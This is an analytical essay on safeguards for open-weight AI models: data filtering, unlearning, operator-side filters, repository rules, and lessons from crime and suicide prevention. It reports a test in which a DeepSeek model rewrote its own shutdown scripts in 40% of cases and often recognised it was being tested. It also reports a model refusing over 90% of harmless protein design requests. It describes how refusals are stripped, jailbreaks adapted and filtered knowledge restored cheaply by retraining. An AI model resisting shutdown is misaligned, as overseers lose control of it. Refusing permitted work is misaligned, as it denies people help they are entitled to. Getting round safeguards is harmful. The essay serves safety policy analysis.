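O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. The test is easy to game, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing should get 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

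Filtering didn't lower the models' scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. This is reassuring, but standard tests could easily miss a gap in something like food safety. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects they didn't measure.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed, in about 10,000 small updates to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it up to that point, far longer than safeguards added after pretraining had lasted.

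After further training on harmless text (Wikipedia articles), the filtered models knew no more about the forbidden subjects than before, while a safeguard added after pretraining quickly stopped working. Filtering therefore has an advantage over refusals, which a firm can accidentally weaken by fine-tuning a model on its own customer conversations.

The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. A model with a search tool could presumably find such material by itself.

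O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the material doesn't need the model. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find the right paper and not understand it. A capable model can explain the paper, compare it with others and point out which step usually goes wrong. The models in this study were too small to do much of this, but newer models can.

Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop the models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. They also tried teaching the models false biology, expecting false beliefs to be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

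### Why removal after training has done worse

The developer in the earlier example, who didn't want a model to discuss chess openings, could try to delete its knowledge of them after training. But the model doesn't store that knowledge in one place. What it learned about the Sicilian Defence is spread across the same billions of numbers as the rules of chess, endgames and a good deal of ordinary English. An edit strong enough to make the openings unrecoverable therefore also damages the model's other knowledge.

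*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, by two researchers at Reflection AI, reports both problems in public models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including geography facts and the ability to program in Perl.

In the geography experiments, the most deeply edited models chose the right completion only 47% to 60% of the time. But when the researchers asked about possible answers one at a time, with questions such as "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No", the models favored the true answer over the others every time. A developer who had run only the first test would have greatly overestimated the edit's effect. All of these edits also damaged the models' other abilities beyond the limit the researchers had set.

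Perl was harder to remove cleanly. When the researchers edited every layer of one model, the share of Perl problems it could solve fell slowly at first and then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which makes it difficult to know when to stop. In five later runs, they set the method to preserve the programming language Bash, but every run damaged Bash before it had removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer went more smoothly and left other skills within the limits in all five runs, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl ability in every run.

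The researchers also found that rounding a model's weights can cancel a small edit. Developers usually train models at high numerical precision and publish them at a lower one, which requires this rounding. In early tests with two methods, the edit looked 2.3 to 7.2 times weaker in the saved copy than during training. A company could therefore verify that its own copy had lost the knowledge and then publish a copy that still has it.

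They conclude that removal after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". This result might not carry over to larger models, or to real weapons work, which involves long procedures instead of single facts. Still, a method that can't cleanly remove Perl from a small model is unlikely to work for virology in a larger one.

A third approach separates dangerous knowledge during pretraining so that the developer can remove it later. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a design that puts knowledge of chosen subjects in separate modules of the network. Deleting a module leaves a model much like one trained on text with that subject filtered out. A single training run can yield several versions, whereas a developer who relies on filtering has to repeat pretraining for each one. A company could publish the version without virology and give vetted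 laboratories the version that includes it.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Tamper resistance is easiest to judge by the cost of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Even at a fairly high rental price of $6 an hour per chip, it would cost only about $200. The filter withstood the attack, so $200 is a minimum for fully recovering the removed knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

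O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the larger obstacle. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That could well be right for knowledge that isn't in the open literature, but it is less persuasive for published science. Part of the $200,000 paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and a current model can do much of the work of finding and sorting papers.

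Computing costs also keep falling. If they fall by a factor of r each year, a safeguard that is to cost at least B to undo after t years must cost

B × rᵗ

to undo today. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year. Together these make r about 4.2. Suppose a developer wants recovery to cost at least $10,000 for three years after release. Since 4.2³ is about 74, recovery would have to cost about $740,000 now, or 3,700 times what the 2025 filter is known to have withstood.

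This may be too pessimistic for any particular model. The threefold figure is for the falling cost of training new models, and retraining an old one on a fixed set of facts may not get cheaper at the same rate. If only chips improve, r is 1.4 and the developer needs about $27,400, or 137 times the 2025 figure. But if somebody publishes a newer, cheaper model with the same knowledge, an attacker can use that instead, and the old filter no longer protects anyone.

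The cost of training a comparable model from scratch also limits what anyone would pay to restore the knowledge removed from an existing one. A model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years at the faster rate.

Larger models should cost more to retrain. If the cost rose in proportion to size, the $200 for a model of about 7 billion parameters would become $20,000 for one of 700 billion. To reach $740,000, the cost would have to rise roughly as size to the power of 1.8, and whether it rises that fast is an open question. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models than from smaller ones. But larger models also tend to learn more from each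 example and can work out more from related material that the filter left in.

Better methods may help more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to catch up with an unfiltered model on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. If that gain carried over to the 700-billion-parameter model, recovery would cost $400,000, a little over half of what the developer needs. The target therefore no longer looks absurd, although nobody has shown that the gain would carry over, and predicting medical papers well isn't the same as being able to help with a weapon.

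A $10,000 cost would not stop a well-funded group, and as with refusals, one person could pay it and post the retrained model for everyone else. That is less likely to happen with filtering, though, because there is less demand. Many people want a model without refusals, for all sorts of reasons, and hobbyists compete to supply them, but very few want one that knows more about enhancing viruses. A volunteer would also have to collect the material, pay for the training and publish a model that hosting sites would have a clear reason to take down.

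### Which kinds of harm a filter can prevent

Filtering works better on some kinds of content than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but it needs no special information to be insulting.

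On this account, filtering suits harms that depend on specific facts, provided that few documents contain those facts and the model can do its ordinary work without them. Parts of biology and chemistry seem to meet all three conditions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers already do some basic filtering, and OpenAI did so for gpt-oss. Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have gone further. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans.

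Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents also removes useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes filtering individual tokens instead, which should remove less of it.

Removing dangerous knowledge is much less suited to hacking. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI found that its models became better at exploiting software flaws as it scaled up their later training. It traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both from Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without this filtering had exploited 90.5% of them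 within three attempts, and the filtered model exploited 81.0%.

The filter roughly doubled the failure rate, but the model still succeeds four times out of five. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested it on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June, on three new test networks. Neither model completed the hardest of the three.

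This wasn't a full test of filtering. According to the Kimi launch post, K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so Moonshot apparently didn't repeat the original pretraining, and the model could have kept whatever it had learned about security then. A filter applied from the beginning of pretraining might remove more, but it probably wouldn't remove enough. Finding a flaw to fix it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and a developer can't filter out the ability to read code closely without ruining the model for programming.

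Other Chinese companies have announced similar steps with less detail. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports, states that Tencent removed its Hy4 model's ability to hack but kept its ability to defend. Moonshot's results are a good reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two.

MiniMax took a different approach with M4, which it describes as having 2.74 trillion parameters. In its own tests, the company found that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and chain software flaws together to attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*,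 an article in the state-run Global Times. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a directory entry based on the launch page, states that the restricted capabilities are in cybersecurity and that MiniMax will release the weights after it finishes its safety evaluations.

Ma doesn't explain how MiniMax restricted the public version, which will matter a great deal once the weights are released. If the public version was only trained to refuse hacking requests, the restriction will last until somebody removes it. If MiniMax left the relevant training out of that version, the restriction should last longer, though it may not limit the model's hacking ability much. A comparison like Moonshot's, run on a copy with the refusals removed, would show whether the restriction goes beyond refusals and how much it limits the model.

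### Whether removal can replace refusals

For biological and chemical weapons, filtering the training data should replace refusals as the main protection in the weights, because a determined actor can remove refusals in minutes but would have to work to restore missing knowledge. Refusals are still worth keeping as a supplement, since the filter will miss some documents and a filtered model will explain a dangerous paper that someone pastes into the prompt. They may stop a curious or angry person using an ordinary app, though not a determined actor.

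Filtering could also let developers train fewer refusals in biology. Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of harmless protein design requests, and refusals like these make little sense in a model that lacks the dangerous details. However, a vaccine researcher who needs those details can't get them from a filtered model by rewording the question or switching to a copy with the refusals removed. The researcher probably has the relevant papers, though, and can give them to the model, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt.

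Neither filtering nor refusal training does much to stop skilled hackers. Filtering, at least in the form that Moonshot tried, leaves most of the hacking ability in place, and stripping the refusals makes all of it available. Refusals can still deter people who would attempt a break-in only if it were easy, though they also hinder defenders somewhat. For the most capable models, the main decision is whether to publish the weights.

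Filtering training data does almost nothing to prevent fraud and harassment. Forging a letter from the tax office takes the same abilities as writing a real one, and a model that had never seen an official letter couldn't help people reply to one. Filtering also does little to stop an agent from deleting backups, because a useful agent has to know how to delete files. In these cases the developer has to train the model's behavior, which for plainly malicious requests means refusal training.

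Self-harm needs refusals for a different reason. A developer could in principle filter out the lethal doses of common medicines, because they are specific facts. But a model needs that knowledge to recognise the danger when a parent says their toddler has just swallowed some tablets, and to tell them to call for help at once. The same model therefore has to be trained to withhold the number from someone who asks how many tablets would kill them.

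## Placing safeguards around the model instead of in it

Supporters of placing safeguards around the model would have developers publish models that refuse little or nothing and leave protection to the operator, meaning whoever runs the model for other people. For example, a developer who can't keep information about lethal doses out of a model could let each app decide whether to withhold it. A poison control service and a homework app could then run the same permissive model, and the homework app would add a filter that blocks questions about how many tablets would kill someone.

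An operator knows things that a developer can't, such as which of a hospital's staff are pharmacists or who is on a bank's security team. Operators can also change a filter in an afternoon. Placing safeguards around the model could spare network defenders and drug designers many mistaken refusals, and it would give people like Hartford the kind of model they want. But it protects people only if their operator adds the safeguards.

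### What an operator can add

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the reply before it reaches the user. Checking both helps because a harmless-looking message, such as a request written as a poem, can still produce a harmful reply.

Most serious filters are classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers traditionally build one by labelling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from these examples, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

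Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model that classifies both users' messages and a model's replies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) notes that its fourteen categories of harm come from Meta's own usage policy, with an emphasis on privacy and intellectual property. In the study's comparison with two other guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, those two agreed with each other fairly well (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Llama Guard was an outlier. The guard models classified as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that four training-data filters had passed as acceptable. An operator who installs a guard model therefore adopts someone else's view of what is harmful, much like an operator who relies on trained refusals.

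OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, avoids this problem by letting operators write the policy. It takes the policy and a text, decides whether the text breaks the policy, and gives its reasoning. A homework app could ban questions about how to overdose and allow questions about a toddler who has swallowed something. If the policy blocked biology homework, the developer could reword it the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform.

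OpenAI limits the expense in its own products by using small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on subjects like biology and self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. In a made-up example, an app receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The fast classifier flags 95% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones, or 50,900 in total. The slow model correctly judges 95% of the flagged messages of each kind, so the app blocks about 900 harmful messages and 2,500 harmless ones. The slow model reads only about a twentieth of the messages, but nearly three in four of the blocked messages are harmless because so few of the million were harmful.

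Moving safeguards out of the weights therefore doesn't end over-refusal, but an operator who sees too many mistakes can loosen the filter.

Operators can also monitor what a customer does over time. One question about how a bank verifies callers means little, but forty such questions from a new account, mixed with requests for scripts, look like preparation for fraud. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists measures a company can take against suspected abuse of a hosted model, including warning customers, slowing their access and closing their accounts. The policy also covers people who reach Claude, a closed model, through cloud providers and resellers.

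Operators can limit what an agent can access. A company can let an agent read invoices without letting it pay them, and can keep backups where the agent can't delete them. These limits work even if the model misunderstands its instructions or somebody tricks it.

### One request in two places

The man who wants a fake tax office letter to frighten a former business partner might use a letter-writing app built on a permissive open-weight model that the app's maker rents from an inference provider. Inference providers run models on their own hardware and charge for access.

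The provider may have checked who the app's maker is before opening the maker's account. When the man types his request, the app's input filter can check whether it breaks a rule against impersonating officials. If he says the letter is a prop for a play, the request may get through, and the model will write the letter. The output filter may then block it because it is a tax demand addressed to a named person at a real address. If the filter doesn't block it, monitoring may detect his third such letter in a week, and the app's maker can close his account.

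At home, he can download the same model and type the same request, and nothing stands between him and the letter.

| Safeguard | In the hosted app | On his own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Repository rules | Can limit which models the provider downloads | Can limit which models he downloads |
| Customer checks | The provider can vet the app's maker, who can vet him | None |
| Input and output filters | The app or the provider can run them | Only if he installs them |
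| Monitoring and account closure | The app or the provider can do both | None |
| Limits on an agent's access | The app's maker sets them | He sets them |
| Refusals in the weights | Present if the developer trained them and nobody has removed them | The same |

Someone running a model on their own computer has a reason to limit an agent's access, since it might delete their files, but no reason to install a filter that would stop them from doing what they want. System-level safeguards on a private computer are therefore more likely to prevent accidents than misuse.

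Refusals are hardest to replace with outside safeguards when the user is impatient or at risk. An angry man may give up if the model on his computer refuses his request. A girl who asks for a starvation diet on the family computer won't have installed a filter, and her parents may not know that such filters exist. If the model was never trained to refuse, it will give her the diet. The same is true of a hosted app whose operator has added no safeguards.

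Filters are also a crude way to respond to people in crisis. If a man says his family would be better off without him and the app blocks his message, he gets an error notice. A better operator would use the filter to detect the crisis and then give the model instructions for responding, like those Goel and colleagues developed with clinicians. That could work well with a permissive model, but it takes much more care than switching on a filter.

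### How much filters helped a DeepSeek model

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares an open-weight model's behavior with and without external guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance. Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through an API, without examining the model's internals, and DeepSeek had no power to change or veto the findings.

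One set of tests covered cases where an agent working on a task comes across the script that will shut it down and may be able to disable that script by editing the file. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

The guardrails therefore prevented about 70% of the rewriting, but a 12% rate is still alarming for an agent that works unsupervised. Both figures could be quite inaccurate, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised that it was being tested, including in the shutdown tests. AsiaOne's earlier report, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), also describes a DeepSeek model that could disable software meant to shut it down.

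Access limits are a better remedy for this problem. If an agent's account has no permission to edit the shutdown script, the agent can't change the script unless it finds a security hole. An operator should withhold that permission whether or not the filters work.

The results on misuse were also mixed. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. These gains support filtering by anyone who hosts the model, particularly since with guardrails it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

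Concordia AI's test is weaker support for dropping refusal training. It put guardrails around a model that already had DeepSeek's safety training, so the results show only what filters add to it. To find out whether filters could replace refusals, someone would have to put the same guardrails around a helpful-only version and measure how much more gets through.

### Rules for repositories and hosts

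A model repository such as Hugging Face is harder to moderate than a video site, where a moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks the rules. A model stripped of its refusal training contains no malware, but it may write some when asked, and so may an ordinary coding model.

Hugging Face's policy addresses this by restricting models according to their purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that it prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the policy can allow most of the thousands of such models on the site. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the site's terms, the company can remove content and suspend accounts. The terms also include a duty to minimise the risk that uploads could be used to produce child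 sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas labels this clause as one for Australian users.

Hugging Face has applied the policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A month later, another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available to users who accepted certain conditions, and so was someone else's version that was labeled as built for offensive cybersecurity. The company didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

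If enforcement depends mainly on how uploaders describe their models, they can avoid it by choosing blander descriptions. Casual criminals would then find the models slightly harder to locate, but the models' capabilities would be unchanged. A ban on all models stripped of their refusals would be easier to apply consistently, but it would hurt novelists, security staff and researchers who study how refusals work. Hugging Face could instead keep these models and require a verified account to download them, which would make casual misuse a little harder and be only a small nuisance to researchers.

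Removed models can also reappear elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people, and thousands of them turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Pirate Face, whose home page is headed *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, passes models directly between users' computers so that no single company can take them down. Still, the 5,000 models on Hugging Face are only about a tenth as many as Civitai deleted. Others may have moved to sites 404 Media didn't check, but the figures are consistent with removal making most of the models harder to find.

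Inference providers have more control than repositories, at least over the largest models, which few people can run at home. Some counter-terrorism specialists therefore want inference providers to vet customers who run models stripped of refusal training at scale. A provider could ask who the customer is, what the model is for and who else will use it, and check whether the answers fit the customer's traffic.

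This proposal is sensible because it concerns a fairly small number of large customers. A bank's security team could pass the checks and get a model that answers its questions, which refusal training can't make possible. It would also be less intrusive than having providers read every prompt, which would deter the hospitals and firms that choose open-weight models to keep their data private.

The checks would miss small models, which people can run on a laptop. They would also miss many customers who rent bare machines and install the model themselves, since the rental company may not know what is running on them. Some providers mainly sell access to models whose refusal training has been removed, and they would have little reason to turn customers away unless the law required it.

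### Whether operators add safeguards

The main objection to relying on operators is that many add no safeguards. The clearest evidence comes from image and video tools. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, which are apps that people publish on Hugging Face for others to use in a web browser. Only 3% showed any evidence of checking their output. In a letter to Hugging Face (2026), a senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee wrote that AI Forensics had reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and that none checked the prompts or images users submitted.

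As a result, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools undressed a woman in a picture in response to a simple request, with no jailbreak. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. It didn't present them as sexual tools, but 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or about three-fifths of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize someone.

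These figures shouldn't be applied directly to text models. Many Spaces are probably hobbyist demonstrations, while a company that sells a customer service chatbot has reputational and legal reasons to add safeguards. The audit also counted only visible evidence of moderation, so it may have missed some protections. A count of the safeguards businesses add when they build chatbots on open-weight models would be much more informative. But the audit shows that when safeguards are optional, nearly everyone in at least one large group of operators may leave them out.

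The reason is more likely to be cost or delay than a shortage of tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, catalogues openly available software for filtering inputs and outputs, though some of it works only in English. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the point where people run it, cites filters that cloud customers can configure. But OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of the total computation for some recent launches on safety reasoning. A two-person company may not want to pay for anything similar, or to make its customers wait while a second model checks each reply.

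Hugging Face could handle some of the safeguarding for operators. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce sexual images of people without their consent, and ran it on Spaces. This suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst apps and require their makers to add filters. It doesn't refute the company's claim about the whole platform, because testing an app occasionally is much easier than scanning everything that passes through it.

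How much refusal training adds depends on how many operators use filters. Suppose a model refuses a share q of harmful requests, a share s of those requests go through systems with a filter, and each filter catches a share f of what it sees. If filters and refusals fail independently, refusal training stops an additional

q × (1 − s × f)

of all harmful requests, beyond what the filters would have stopped anyway. Take q as 0.8 and f as 0.9. If only 3% of harmful requests meet a filter, refusals stop another 78 in every 100. If half do, refusals stop another 44, and if 90% do, another 15. (The values are illustrative, and some of the people refused will get what they want elsewhere.)

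The independence assumption somewhat overstates the value of refusals, because a request subtle enough to fool the model will often fool the filter too. Even so, filters would have to be very common, including where they matter most, before refusals became redundant. If banks and hospitals filter carefully but companion apps for teenagers don't, a high average rate of filtering could hide the most important gaps.

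### What travels with the file

Developers increasingly accept that their filters are not included when they publish a model's weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek policy published on December 3 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. Before releasing weights, the company will turn off its external guardrails and test the model again for cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

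This is the right comparison for someone who downloads the model and doesn't modify it. But it keeps the trained refusals in place, so DeepSeek should also test a copy without them, as the Apertus team and Thinking Machines have done.

The effects of pretraining data filtering, refusal training and other safety training all come with a model's weights. But for harmful requests involving threats, fraud or self-harm, trained refusals are the only protection already working when someone loads the model.

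A developer could publish a permissive model together with a guard model and software that runs both by default. Many ordinary users would probably leave the guard on. However, most people who run models at home use third-party software, and its makers might leave the guard out to save memory. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs about 16 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard is a modified version of the same model, so running both could take about twice as much.

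Busy or careless operators will often neither add filters nor remove refusals, so their customers are better off with a model that refuses by default. A developer could publish that model for everyone and license a helpful-only version to hosts that agree to run filters and vet their customers. A host might leak the helpful-only version, but people who wanted a model without refusals could already have removed them from the public one.

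## What crime and suicide prevention show about easily bypassed barriers

Studies of language models reveal little about how often people give up when a model refuses a request. Criminologists and suicide researchers have spent half a century on the similar question of what people do when they meet a barrier they could get around.

Situational crime prevention tries to reduce a specific crime by changing the circumstances in which people commit it, for instance by fitting better locks, rather than the people themselves. The criminologist Ronald Clarke made the case for it in 1980. Means restriction applies the same idea to suicide by making a lethal method harder to obtain.

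Crime prevention and suicide prevention both face the objection that people who can't do something one way will do it another way, which is called displacement. A burglar who can't get into one house may try the house next door, come back at a different time, bring a different tool or take up shoplifting. The opposite also happens when thieves who hear about new locks on one street avoid the next street as well. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

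### Making a method of suicide harder to use

Clarke began studying suicide in the 1980s because it seemed a hard test of whether opportunity affects behavior. According to Lester in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, Clarke and Pat Mayhew reasoned that if opportunity affects even an act as strongly motivated as suicide, it should also affect most crime.

British household gas once contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, but suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide in the 1960s and 1970s. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Other methods remained available throughout, but most of the people who would have used gas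 apparently didn't turn to them.

The size of that majority depends on which years one compares. In 1963, about 2,290 of 5,714 suicides (40%) were by gas. Total suicides then fell by 2,021, which is 88% of the 1963 gas suicides. Lester reports that over a longer period, from 1958 to 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 but suicides by all other methods rose by 1,275, so the net fall was only 52% of the fall in gas suicides.

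Both percentages assume that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level, but they might have risen anyway because unemployment was growing. *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* (Kreitman and Platt) found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980. But *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that non-gas suicides had risen markedly in some groups, and that in certain groups the rise seemed to offset the fall in gas suicides.

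Results from other countries are mixed. Suicides didn't fall overall in Scotland or the Netherlands when the gas became safer. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute this to an unrelated rise in suicides by other methods. Lester found support for that explanation in Scotland, but in the Netherlands he found signs that people had switched methods.

Lester also found that regions with more gun ownership had more gun suicides and fewer suicides by other methods, which suggests that some people switch methods. American regions with more guns also had more gun homicides, but not significantly fewer homicides by other means. The homicide results are closer to AI misuse, since the victim is someone else, but they are correlations between regions that differ in many other ways.

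A limit on the size of medicine packs is closer to refusal training, because a customer can get around it by visiting a second shop. In September 1998 the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 elsewhere. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used the trend in deaths before the law to project how many would have followed without it. From late 1998 to 2009, England and Wales averaged 17 fewer deaths a quarter than projected, a reduction of 43%, or 765 deaths in total. Under the more cautious assumption that deaths would have stopped rising in 1998 anyway, the reduction was 35%.

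However, the number of people who came to hospital in England after a non-fatal paracetamol overdose didn't fall, so the limit seems to have made overdoses smaller but not less common. Hawton and colleagues explain that many people take whatever is in the house, especially when they act on impulse. The study therefore doesn't show what share of people gave up because of the limit, even though the limit is as easy to bypass as refusal training.

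It does suggest that a barrier can reduce the damage done by people who carry on regardless, a benefit that the formula for the harm refusals avoid leaves out. If the man in the chat app writes the tax office letter himself after the model refuses, the letter may be less convincing and do less harm. The formula counts that refusal as a complete failure because he didn't give up.

Researchers disagree about how much the pack limits achieved. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared deaths from several drugs up to 2004. Deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly to deaths from paracetamol, so the decline may have been part of a wider trend. Aspirin is a poor comparison because the same law limited its pack sizes, but antidepressants had no such limit. Buckley and Gunnell (2007),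 in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, thought Morgan and colleagues' conclusion might well puzzle readers, since average annual paracetamol deaths had fallen from 212 to 154.

Hawton and colleagues had five more years of data, and their result hardly changed when they adjusted for the fall in other poisonings. But the sudden drop in 1998 disappeared when they moved the starting point back nine months, to when pack sizes began to change. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* also notes that the benefits didn't appear in Scotland. The pack limits probably saved lives in England and Wales, though perhaps fewer than 765.

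### Locks on new cars and locks on all cars

In the 1960s and 1970s, three countries introduced steering locks, which stop a thief from steering a parked car without the key. Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* compares the results. West Germany required the locks on new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and on those already on the road by mid-1962. Motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. An earlier study had reported a 63% fall for cars, but Webb explains that it counted motorcycles in its 1960 figure and not in its 1963 figure.

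British manufacturers agreed to fit steering column locks only to new cars, starting in 1970. Three years later, thefts of motor vehicles were 42% higher than in 1969. The locks did protect the cars that had them. In the sample from the original British study, *Steering column locks and car theft*, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles to 5.1%, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled. The study suggested that owners would benefit properly only if every car got a lock at the same time.

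Even in West Germany, some thieves may have switched to mopeds, many of which were too slow for the law to cover. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of vehicle thefts. These thefts fell sharply after the country introduced a helmet law, which made a thief without a helmet easy to spot. Webb found no sign that the thieves went back to cars. Years of locked cars may have broken the habit of stealing them, a benefit that would not show up in a count of displaced thefts.

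Refusal training on open-weight models is much closer to the British policy. A developer can train its next model to refuse, but people can keep using older models that refuse less, or copies of newer ones with the refusal training removed. Britain's unprotected cars would eventually wear out, and researchers expected the share of London cars with steering locks to rise from 37% in 1973 to 81% by 1980. But downloaded models don't wear out, and old ones are still good enough for some kinds of misuse, such as writing a threatening letter.

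Webb concludes from the British figures that the locks reduced casual theft but not determined theft. Joyriders usually abandon the cars they take, so the police recover them, while cars stolen for money tend to disappear. The share of stolen cars that stayed missing grew over the years, although some of the missing cars were probably insurance frauds.

This fits the expectation that refusals mainly stop casual misusers, but casual offenders can also do serious harm. According to US reports from the 1960s, joyriders were 47 to 200 times as likely as other drivers to have an accident. A developer shouldn't assume that people who give up easily would always have done little damage, though this is often true.

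Stronger devices later achieved much more than steering locks. According to Russell Webster's summary of the UK government's *Reducing criminal opportunity*, car theft fell by more than 80% over about twenty years. The government researchers mainly credited better security, above all electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key. Because an immobiliser is far harder to defeat than a steering lock, its success is a better argument for tamper-resistant safeguards, if anyone can build them, than for ordinary refusals.

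### How often crime moves elsewhere

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the best-known review of displacement. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Many looked in several ways, so there were more than 570 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

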